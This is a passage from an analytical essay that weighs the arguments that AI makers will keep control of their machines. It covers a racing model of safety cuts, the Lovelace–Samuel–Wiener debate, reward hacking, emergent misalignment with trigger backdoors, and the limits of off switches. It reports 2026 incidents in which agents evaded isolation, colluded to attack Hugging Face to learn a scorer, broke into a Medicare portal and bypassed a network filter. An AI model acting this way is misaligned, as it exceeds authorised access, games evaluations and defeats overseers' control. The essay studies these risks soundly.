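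But in the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor withdraw part of their original argument. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, when slow adoption by customers gives no protection. They also say that known methods would have prevented the July break-in and that OpenAI had not used them. This weakens the argument that builders will keep machines under control because they have every reason to, since OpenAI had the same reason and still left out available precautions.

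### A race in which everyone sees the danger

Even a maker that understands the fault and would bear the harm may feel unable to wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

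A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team is then better off by *e*. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two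 sides balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

If each team instead knows its own capability but not the others', a weak team takes bigger risks to make up for its weakness. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is its capability divided by *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, again up to a limit of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, but it takes more risk the closer the runner-up is. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) a team with a lead of 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster.

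The table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas when μ = 2. At that value, the strongest possible team's lead over the weakest is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
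| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher μ, because cutting corners then gains a team less. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, since a team that does not know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. More teams usually raise the risk, but not always. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams gamble in that case and the best of five is seldom weak. More information usually raises the risk too, but when capability counts for little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

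Nobody can measure μ or enmity for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model leaves out regulators and customers, and it assumes that a company that finishes second gets nothing, although second place in the software business can be very profitable. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would say that reliability is part of what customers pay for. In some conditions the model supports the doubters. For example, two teams choose complete safety when nobody knows who is ahead. Still, the teams resemble the two firms that both automated. Every team knows the odds and counts a disaster as the worst possible result, yet most of the races in the table carry a substantial risk.

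### Who could let the builders wait

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer ordinary regulation, industry by industry, as with steamboats and mines. Some people who dismiss the idea of a takeover agree that the companies need outside rules. An essay in Persuasion treats runaway machines as a science-fiction cliché, but it argues for government standards and against leaving AI to companies "gunning to drive each other out of business".

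National rules do not bind foreign rivals, but Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for governments to race each other to cut safety, because most accidents would hurt the country that allowed them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never set off a race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison works for accidents with local victims, such as those caused by a faulty hospital system, but not for a takeover, which would not stop at a border. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

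Companies also seem to have little time to wait. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. They were arguing that governments should put less effort into keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands and more into strengthening society's defences. But if adversaries can catch up that quickly, a company that spends a year on a safety problem can expect to lose its lead.

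### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused or delayed training several times in 2026. After the July break-in it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and stopped its riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

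OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the year's best evidence for the doubters, because OpenAI found the fault before customers had the product and gave up a launch over it despite strong competitors. The pauses are weaker evidence because most of them came after something had already gone wrong.

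Other events that year fit the racing model better. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Teams with small leads behave much the same way in the model.

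The pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability, with its most dangerous functions restricted. Restarting is reasonable if the company has fixed the problem, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). That month OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents and said that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer", according to *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (The Indian Express).

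On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The other two proposals depend on other companies and governments. Anthropic could slow down without them if doing so were in its commercial interest.

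Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a suspicion that the real reason the companies want to slow down is that they are spending enormous sums on a race nobody can win. That may be true, but it makes little difference to the argument. A company that doesn't dare to slow down alone is in the same position whether it wants to save money or avoid a disaster.

An enforceable rule would change that position, as the fine did for the two firms deciding whether to automate, but the White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with President Trump to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing. If an auditor asked for six months of repairs while a rival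 was about to release its own model, the company could refuse without breaking any law.

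## "A machine does only what its makers put into it"

According to the authorship argument, a machine does only what its designers put into it, so even a careless company rushing to beat its rivals would produce nothing worse than a bad product. Everyday experience seems to support this. When a payroll program underpays someone, an engineer can usually trace the error to a line of code that a person wrote.

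### Lovelace and Turing

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the argument its classic wording in 1843, in notes she added to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage had designed this mechanical computer but never finished it. In the last note, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

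Lovelace claimed less than people who quote her often assume. She was not writing about danger or control, and in an earlier note she pointed out that the engine could solve a problem that nobody had worked through beforehand, as long as somebody knew which operations to order. By her count, three instruction cards used repeatedly could do the work of 330 in eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations. She even thought the engine might reach results that no human calculator could obtain.

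In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) answered this objection by saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people who deny this wrongly assume, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He also described a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester. Given any sixteen-figure number, it returned another, and he defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one.

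This reply is weak by itself because a surprise may show only that the person was careless, as Turing expected his critics to say. His other reply is stronger because it concerns machines whose methods nobody knows. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. He predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Some readers might find this paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to settle everything it does. Turing answered that the rules for learning stay fixed while the rules the machine learns can be replaced, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. The comparison is apt because the people who wrote the Constitution decided how later laws would be made, but not what most of them would say.

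### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised a question that Lovelace and Turing had not been arguing about, which was who would end up in charge. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, his article in the journal Science, describes a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. People conclude from this that a machine made by people must always remain subject to them, because they can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. Wiener complained that many had used this reasoning to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

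Wiener rejected both parts on the evidence of a program that played checkers (draughts). After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. His conclusion goes further than the example supports, because the programmer had lost only some games and could turn the computer off at any point.

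Wiener's argument about purposes is better. In stories about magic, wishes come true too literally. A man in "The Monkey's Paw" asks for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener thought automatic machines would fail people in the same way. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody wants, and a machine that had learned from war games might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation. People therefore need to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really have. Wiener also worried that people would notice a mistake too late to intervene, but whether they could switch a machine off is a separate question.

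Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone put into it comes out. Its apparent intentions are those of its programmer, "or they are subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

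Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions is a large concession, because the unwanted bottles in Wiener's factory result from exactly this kind of intention. The owner intended high output, and the machine derived everything else by following its rules. Wiener's disasters require only a badly stated purpose and a machine that is good at pursuing it, not a machine with a will. Samuel could therefore be right about what a machine is without having shown that it stays under anyone's control.

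Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel also expected people to stay in control because a machine can do nothing until somebody has shown it how to proceed, and showing it takes more understanding than the machine will have. Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers. He thought someone building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Even if one were built, he expected people to improve such machines only as they learned more about thinking, so people's control would grow along with the machines' capability.

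Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". That was a fair verdict on the machines built in the two decades since their dispute. But his own 1959 paper on checkers, published in IBM's research journal, had described two ways to make a learning machine. In the first, which Samuel called the neural-net approach, an engineer starts with a randomly connected network and shapes its behaviour by reward and punishment. Samuel expected this to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical ones were a long way off. In the second, a programmer designs a system to learn one particular thing. Samuel chose the second approach because it was much more efficient at the time.

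The chatbots and agents of 2026 come from the approach Samuel passed over. They do not quite fit the exception he allowed, because they are not copies of the brain. But developers have made them vastly more capable without a comparable gain in understanding how they work, which Samuel thought could not happen.

### What Samuel put into his checkers program

Samuel's program is a good test of the argument because he described so carefully which parts of it were his. It could not examine every possible game. By Samuel's estimate that would mean exploring about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second. So the program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score:

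score = (weight 1 × measure 1) + (weight 2 × measure 2) + …

Each measure was a number describing the board, such as one side's advantage in pieces, and its weight set how much it counted. The program chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program.

Samuel's checkers program learned by comparing its immediate score for a position with the score it reached after looking ahead. When the two differed, it adjusted the weights in its scoring formula to bring the immediate score closer to the look-ahead score. One version, Alpha, kept adjusting its weights while it played against another, Beta, which adopted Alpha's weights when Alpha did well. In the first seven games Alpha's play was, in Samuel's words, "extremely poor". After 28 games it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that a computer could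 learn to play better than the author of its program in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

Samuel supplied the rules of checkers, the list of measures and the learning procedure. He also fixed one part of the score so that the program always counted having more pieces than its opponent as an advantage. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that part, the program would have learned to get better and better at giving its pieces away. It would have pursued either aim equally well, so in this respect its purpose did come from Samuel.

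Samuel did not supply the weights that made the program good at checkers, and some of what he did supply was wrong. In a second series of tests, many of the measures started with the wrong sign, so the program counted strengths as weaknesses or the reverse. The program detected these errors after 13 or 14 games, and its learning procedure corrected them. Lovelace's engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Samuel did not know how to order a computer to play checkers better than he could, but he did know how to order it to find out how.

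A doubter can fairly answer that the program's skill was narrow. Samuel attributed its victories over him to memory, accuracy and speed, and denied that it used any information or technique unavailable to humans. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, his later paper on an improved version, reports that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

A footnote to the 1959 paper describes a problem that researchers now call reward hacking, in which a program scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what people wanted the measure to capture. Samuel's learning procedure favoured weights that made the program's quick estimate agree with its later one. A program could achieve perfect agreement, and still play terribly, by scoring every position on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel prevented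 this by forcing the program to count pieces. The example supports both sides of the argument, because the measure did not match his intention, but he was attentive enough to notice and fix the problem in time.

### Four meanings of "put in"

In a later book, Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, asked whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* the Devil seems to owe every power he has to God, who made him, and he opposes God anyway. Whatever one makes of the theology, the example separates where a creature's powers come from and whose side it is on. The phrase "put in" runs together four things that can come apart in the same way:

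- People *caused* a behaviour if it would not have happened without something they did.
- They *foresaw* it if somebody expected it.
- They *intended* it if somebody wanted it.
- They can *control* it if they are able to stop or change it in time.

| Case | Caused | Foreseen | Intended | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll program pays the right wages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Samuel's program finds a winning move he had missed | Yes | No | Only in general terms | Yes |
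| A chatbot invents a legal case | Yes | Only in general terms | No | Partly |
| A ballistic missile flies to its target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not after launch |
| The Morris worm clogs the early internet | Yes | No | No | No |

The worm is the most awkward case for the argument that a machine does only what its makers put into it, because it involved no learning and people still lost control of it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote and released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread, but it copied itself much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of machines, and he could not stop it.

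The authorship argument works only if "put in" means the same thing in both premises. If it means "caused", the first premise is that a machine does only what its designers cause it to do, which is close enough to true. But the second premise is then that designers will never cause anything that leads to a takeover, even by accident, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

If "put in" means "intended", the second premise becomes believable, since very few designers want a takeover, though some people do welcome machine successors. But the first premise becomes false, because machines regularly do things that no designer intended. The same problem arises if "put in" means "foreseen". If the first premise means that machines do only what their designers can control, it no longer follows from the fact that people made them, and it needs separate support, such as evidence that off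 switches and monitoring always work.

The argument sounds stronger than it is because a reader can accept the first premise in the sense of "caused" and the second in the sense of "intended" without noticing the change. This does no harm for the payroll program, because all four meanings apply at once. Training makes it much more common for only some of them to apply.

### How training opens the gap

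Suppose a developer wants an agent that repairs faulty software. One of its practice tasks is a shop's program that miscalculates delivery charges. Ten tests accompany it, each listing an order and the correct charge. An automatic scorer gives the agent 1 if the repaired program passes all ten tests, and 0 if it fails any. (All the numbers here are invented.)

An honest repair requires the agent to work out the shop's pricing rule and correct the code. It succeeds in 60% of attempts, so it earns 0.6 on average. The agent can instead add ten lines that recognise the ten test orders and return the listed charges, which programmers call special-casing the tests. The program then passes every test but still overcharges all the other customers. If the scorer's checks catch special-casing 5% of the time, it earns 0.95 on average.

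Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. In a simplified version, each round multiplies the share of attempts that use each approach by its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose the agent starts by special-casing one attempt in a hundred, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each round multiplies those odds by the ratio of the average scores, 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. After 10 rounds the agent special-cases half of its attempts, and after 20 rounds it special-cases 99% of them. No designer added the shortcut. Training made it common because the agent already used it occasionally, as a model that has learned from code written by people may do, and because it scored higher.

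A developer who notices the shortcut can get rid of it. Special-casing earns less reward than honest work once the checks catch it more than 40% of the time. A second set of tests with different orders, hidden from the agent, would probably catch nearly all of it. But the threshold is higher for harder tasks. If honest repairs succeed in only 10% of attempts, the checks have to catch more than 90% of the shortcuts. Developers therefore need their most reliable checks on the hardest tasks, which are also the hardest for people to check.

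A second problem can arise even when the score matches the intention perfectly. Suppose the tests covered every possible order, so that only a correct program could pass. An agent could still earn full marks by tending to repair faults, to do whatever makes a test report success, or to do whatever satisfies the scorer. The score does not distinguish between these tendencies as long as they lead to the same actions in training. They can lead to different actions later, for instance when the agent gains access to the scorer itself.

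In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a simple example of a machine learning a goal its makers didn't intend. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right even though the reward was correctly specified as reaching the coin.

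### Training on bad code

The second gap can be much wider with language models, as Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Misalignment means that a system pursues ends, or uses means, that its makers or users did not intend. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a short extra round of training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security hole and no warning about it. The examples did not mention power, violence or people's place in the world.

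They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others offered harmful advice. In a comparison training set, the code was just as insecure, but the user explained that it was for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear after that training. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent malice of the original examples as well as from the code.

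In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. That model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have missed the problem. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the later journal version published in Nature in January 2026, reports the effect in several leading models, with misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

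These percentages do not describe ordinary chatbots, because the researchers deliberately trained their models on bad examples and chose the questions. Giving an alarming answer in a conversation is also very different from doing something alarming. But even people who deliberately taught a model one bad habit did not know what else they were teaching it, and this counts heavily against the claim that a machine does only what its designers put in, if that means what they intended or foresaw.

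### Cheating on tests, and the Hugging Face incident

Reward hacking has become common enough to interfere with measurement. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust.

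Suppose that in 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 45, passes by cheating in 20 and fails in 35. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 56% if the testers discard those attempts. Whether the model reaches the 50% mark therefore depends on how the testers score cheating. METR did detect the cheating in its tests, but even though it specializes in testing such systems, it could not design tasks that measured only what it wanted to measure.

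The most serious case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that it had probably been carried out by a swarm of its own agents, which it had been testing for their ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

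METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

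People caused this, since OpenAI had trained the agents, written the test and started it. But OpenAI did not intend an attack on another company, and it does not seem to have foreseen one, since it did not connect the attack with its own agents until nine days after it began. During that time, OpenAI's ability to shut the agents down was of little use because it did not know that it needed to. OpenAI did regain control, and what happened was far from a takeover.

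The coding example would lead one to expect the motive that METR describes. If training rewards whatever satisfies a scorer, finding out how the scorer works is useful on almost any task. Samuel might have called this motive a subsidiary intention derived from the programmer's own. That description would be accurate, but it would not have protected Hugging Face. The explanation is still an inference. Investigators can read the agents' messages to one another, but the messages do not establish which part of training produced the behaviour, and about 500 of the agents did not join in.

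### Have machines originated anything?

Lovelace also denied that the engine could discover mathematical truths for itself. In 1956 the Logic Theory Program found its own proofs of theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and at least one was shorter and more elegant than theirs, according to Burck. This is only a small counterexample, because people already knew that those theorems were true.

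FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of its hardest tier and then solved the last one that had defeated every AI system, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The people who set such problems already know the answers, so a high score shows great skill but doesn't show that a machine has discovered anything. The setters also make mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, as it reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

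New theorems are a better test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Readers can therefore confirm that the reasoning in those proofs is valid without trusting OpenAI or the model. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had already proved it.

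The rest are less certain. OpenAI has said that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The collection includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. The Next Web adds that the Hodge proof did not follow the standard procedure, which is a particular reason to wait for specialists to check it. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A company's announcement of a result that famous should count as a claim until independent mathematicians have checked it.

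If even a few of the formally checked theorems are new, Lovelace's remark is no longer true of machines in general. A defender of the remark could say that the model only recombined mathematics it had learned from people. Turing answered a similar objection by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. A standard of originality strict enough to exclude the model would also exclude most human mathematicians.

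Originality does not make a machine dangerous, however. Its makers asked for a new proof, and they can leave it unused. The theorems do undermine one reason for confidence, the belief that a machine's plans can contain only ideas that some person has already had. If a model can find a proof that no mathematician had thought of, people should not assume they can list in advance every way it might satisfy a scorer.

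### How much the makers still put in

A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still call the incident an industrial accident. OpenAI chose to test the agents' hacking ability, gave them their tools and failed to isolate them properly. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, known precautions would have prevented the break-in. The sceptic can therefore argue that describing it as the machines' own doing lets the company off too lightly. This is a good point about blame, and it also shows that people could have controlled the agents, which matters for how likely a loss of control is. But it does not show that OpenAI intended or foresaw what the agents did, since most industrial accidents involve known precautions that somebody left out.

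*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a more reassuring finding about the models trained on insecure code. Researchers at OpenAI found patterns inside the affected models that resembled a misaligned character, as if the extra training had led the model to imitate a villain from its earlier training text. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. So developers can detect some unintended tendencies and correct them with little further training, at least when they know what to look for.

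Training does shape behaviour a great deal. The original GPT-4o gave none of the misaligned answers, because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless and had mostly succeeded. Millions of people use such systems every day and usually get what they asked for. Designers' purposes do influence what these systems do, much as Samuel's preference for having more pieces influenced his program. This is a reason to think a takeover less likely than if developers chose their machines' aims at random.

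Even if machines mostly do what their makers intend, the exceptions add up as machines do more. An agent that acts as intended in 99.9% of its tasks will depart from its makers' intentions about a thousand times in a million tasks. There would be no such departures if machines did only what their makers put into them. Most will be trivial, and people will catch many of the others.

If models behave as they do because they imitate what people have written, as the sceptic argues, then what people put into them includes a century and a half of stories about machines that turn on their makers, starting with Butler's. A model can learn from these stories without any developer intending it. Developers can filter the stories out or train against them, but then they are working to achieve the control over what goes into the machine that the authorship argument took for granted.

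## "What people built, people can switch off"

Someone who accepts that a machine may do things nobody intended can still think a takeover impossible, because people can always pull the plug. This argument doesn't depend on how the machine works or what it wants:

1. AI cannot run without electricity, cooling, chips, networks and human upkeep.
2. People control all of these and can withdraw them.
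3. Therefore people can stop any AI system before it takes over.

*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Live Science, puts the case well. AI relies on technicians and long supply chains, and much of what it needs is scarce and fragile. If people cut the power, disable the cooling or disconnect the network, a hostile machine stops "in most scenarios". The piece adds that a truly intelligent machine would understand that destroying the industry it runs on would be self-defeating.

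The first premise is true of every AI system in 2026, and it will probably stay true for years, since no chip industry or power grid runs without people. But it justifies "never" only if it stays true even after robots can do the maintenance.

In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He was allowing that this might work, without claiming that it would. In another talk from about that time, he said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads such remarks as satire aimed at intellectuals who cared too much about their own power, so they are poor evidence of what Turing expected. But Gonçalves also thinks Turing sincerely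 believed such machines were possible.

### Needing people and obeying them

A landowner may depend on farmhands for every meal and still rule over them. The farmhands could starve him out, but only if they acted together and were willing to face the consequences. Similarly, a machine that needs technicians has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to obey them.

Machines that still needed people would defeat themselves by exterminating them, which is a good reason to doubt that they would do it. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover, which can leave everyone alive. Live Science suggests that advanced AI would be most likely to gain control by misleading people and manipulating institutions. If that happened, technicians might keep the data centres running without ever thinking they were on the machines' side.

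### What a working off switch requires

People can rely on switching a system off only if five conditions hold:

- somebody notices that something is wrong;
- they can reach every copy of the system;
- they act before the damage is beyond repair;
- they can bear the cost of doing without the system;
- whoever controls the switch is willing to use it.

A shutdown needs all five of these conditions. As an illustration, if each held independently 95% of the time, all five would hold about 77% of the time. If each held 99% of the time, all five would hold about 95% of the time. In practice the conditions aren't independent, because a fault that people notice late may have spread to more computers and become more expensive to stop.

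A failed attempt to switch off a machine is rarely final, however. If the damage is small, people can try again the next day with better information. The argument is therefore stronger for ordinary faults than for a fault that people get only one chance to stop.

### How long it took to notice the Medicare break-in

OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents. In another case that summer, it took almost two months. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public data.

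Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
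| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the break-in | 97 |

OpenAI found the break-in only by going back over billions of training and test runs. It then waited about four weeks before writing to an address meant for tips from the public. The government's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

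OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent in seconds on 19 June, but nobody there knew of any reason to. By August the agent had probably stopped running. The harm seems to have been slight, since the portal held aggregated statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. More destructive behaviour might have attracted attention sooner. Still, the case shows that a company can fail to use a working off switch because it doesn't know anything is wrong.

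People can learn to notice intrusions faster. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Staff can also stop the training when the alarm goes off, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

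Two days is a great improvement on 83, but that is OpenAI's own claim. An alarm for odd internet use will also catch only that kind of trouble. When Kwon spoke, AI companies could still choose whether to tell Australia about such incidents. The government has since promised to make reporting compulsory and set up a regulator, under a law it plans to introduce in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

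### Machines that are faster than their overseers

Real-time monitoring helps only if people can react in time. In his 1960 article, Wiener granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but he worried that this could happen long after the machine had finished its task. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because the limbs send back no information about their position. Similarly, the overseers of a fast machine may have a working switch and still not know "until too late, when to turn it off".

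Suppose a faulty system sends 1,000 instructions a second. Its operators need ten minutes to notice the fault, twenty to agree on a shutdown and one to carry it out. By then the system has sent 1.86 million instructions. If engineers cut the last step from one minute to one second, the total falls by only about 3%. Nearly all the delay comes from noticing and deciding, so a faster switch would hardly help.

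The obvious remedy is to let another machine do the switching off. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. This is a good answer to Wiener when software can measure a clear sign of trouble. A falling price is easy to measure, but an agent collecting health statistics without permission can look much like one that has permission. A cut-off sensitive enough to catch the unauthorized agent might keep stopping the authorized one, and operators tend to turn off alarms that are usually wrong.

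People can act too late even when a machine works slowly. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He finds out late because the harm shows up in unsold stock, not on the production line. The same could happen with gradual disempowerment, because people might have decades to act but no obvious moment to do so.

### Reaching every copy

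Unlike a steam engine, a trained model can be in many places at once, because it is a file that anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run. Live Science accepts that an AI system could copy itself and run as many instances that communicate with one another. Cutting the power to one building would stop only the copies running there.

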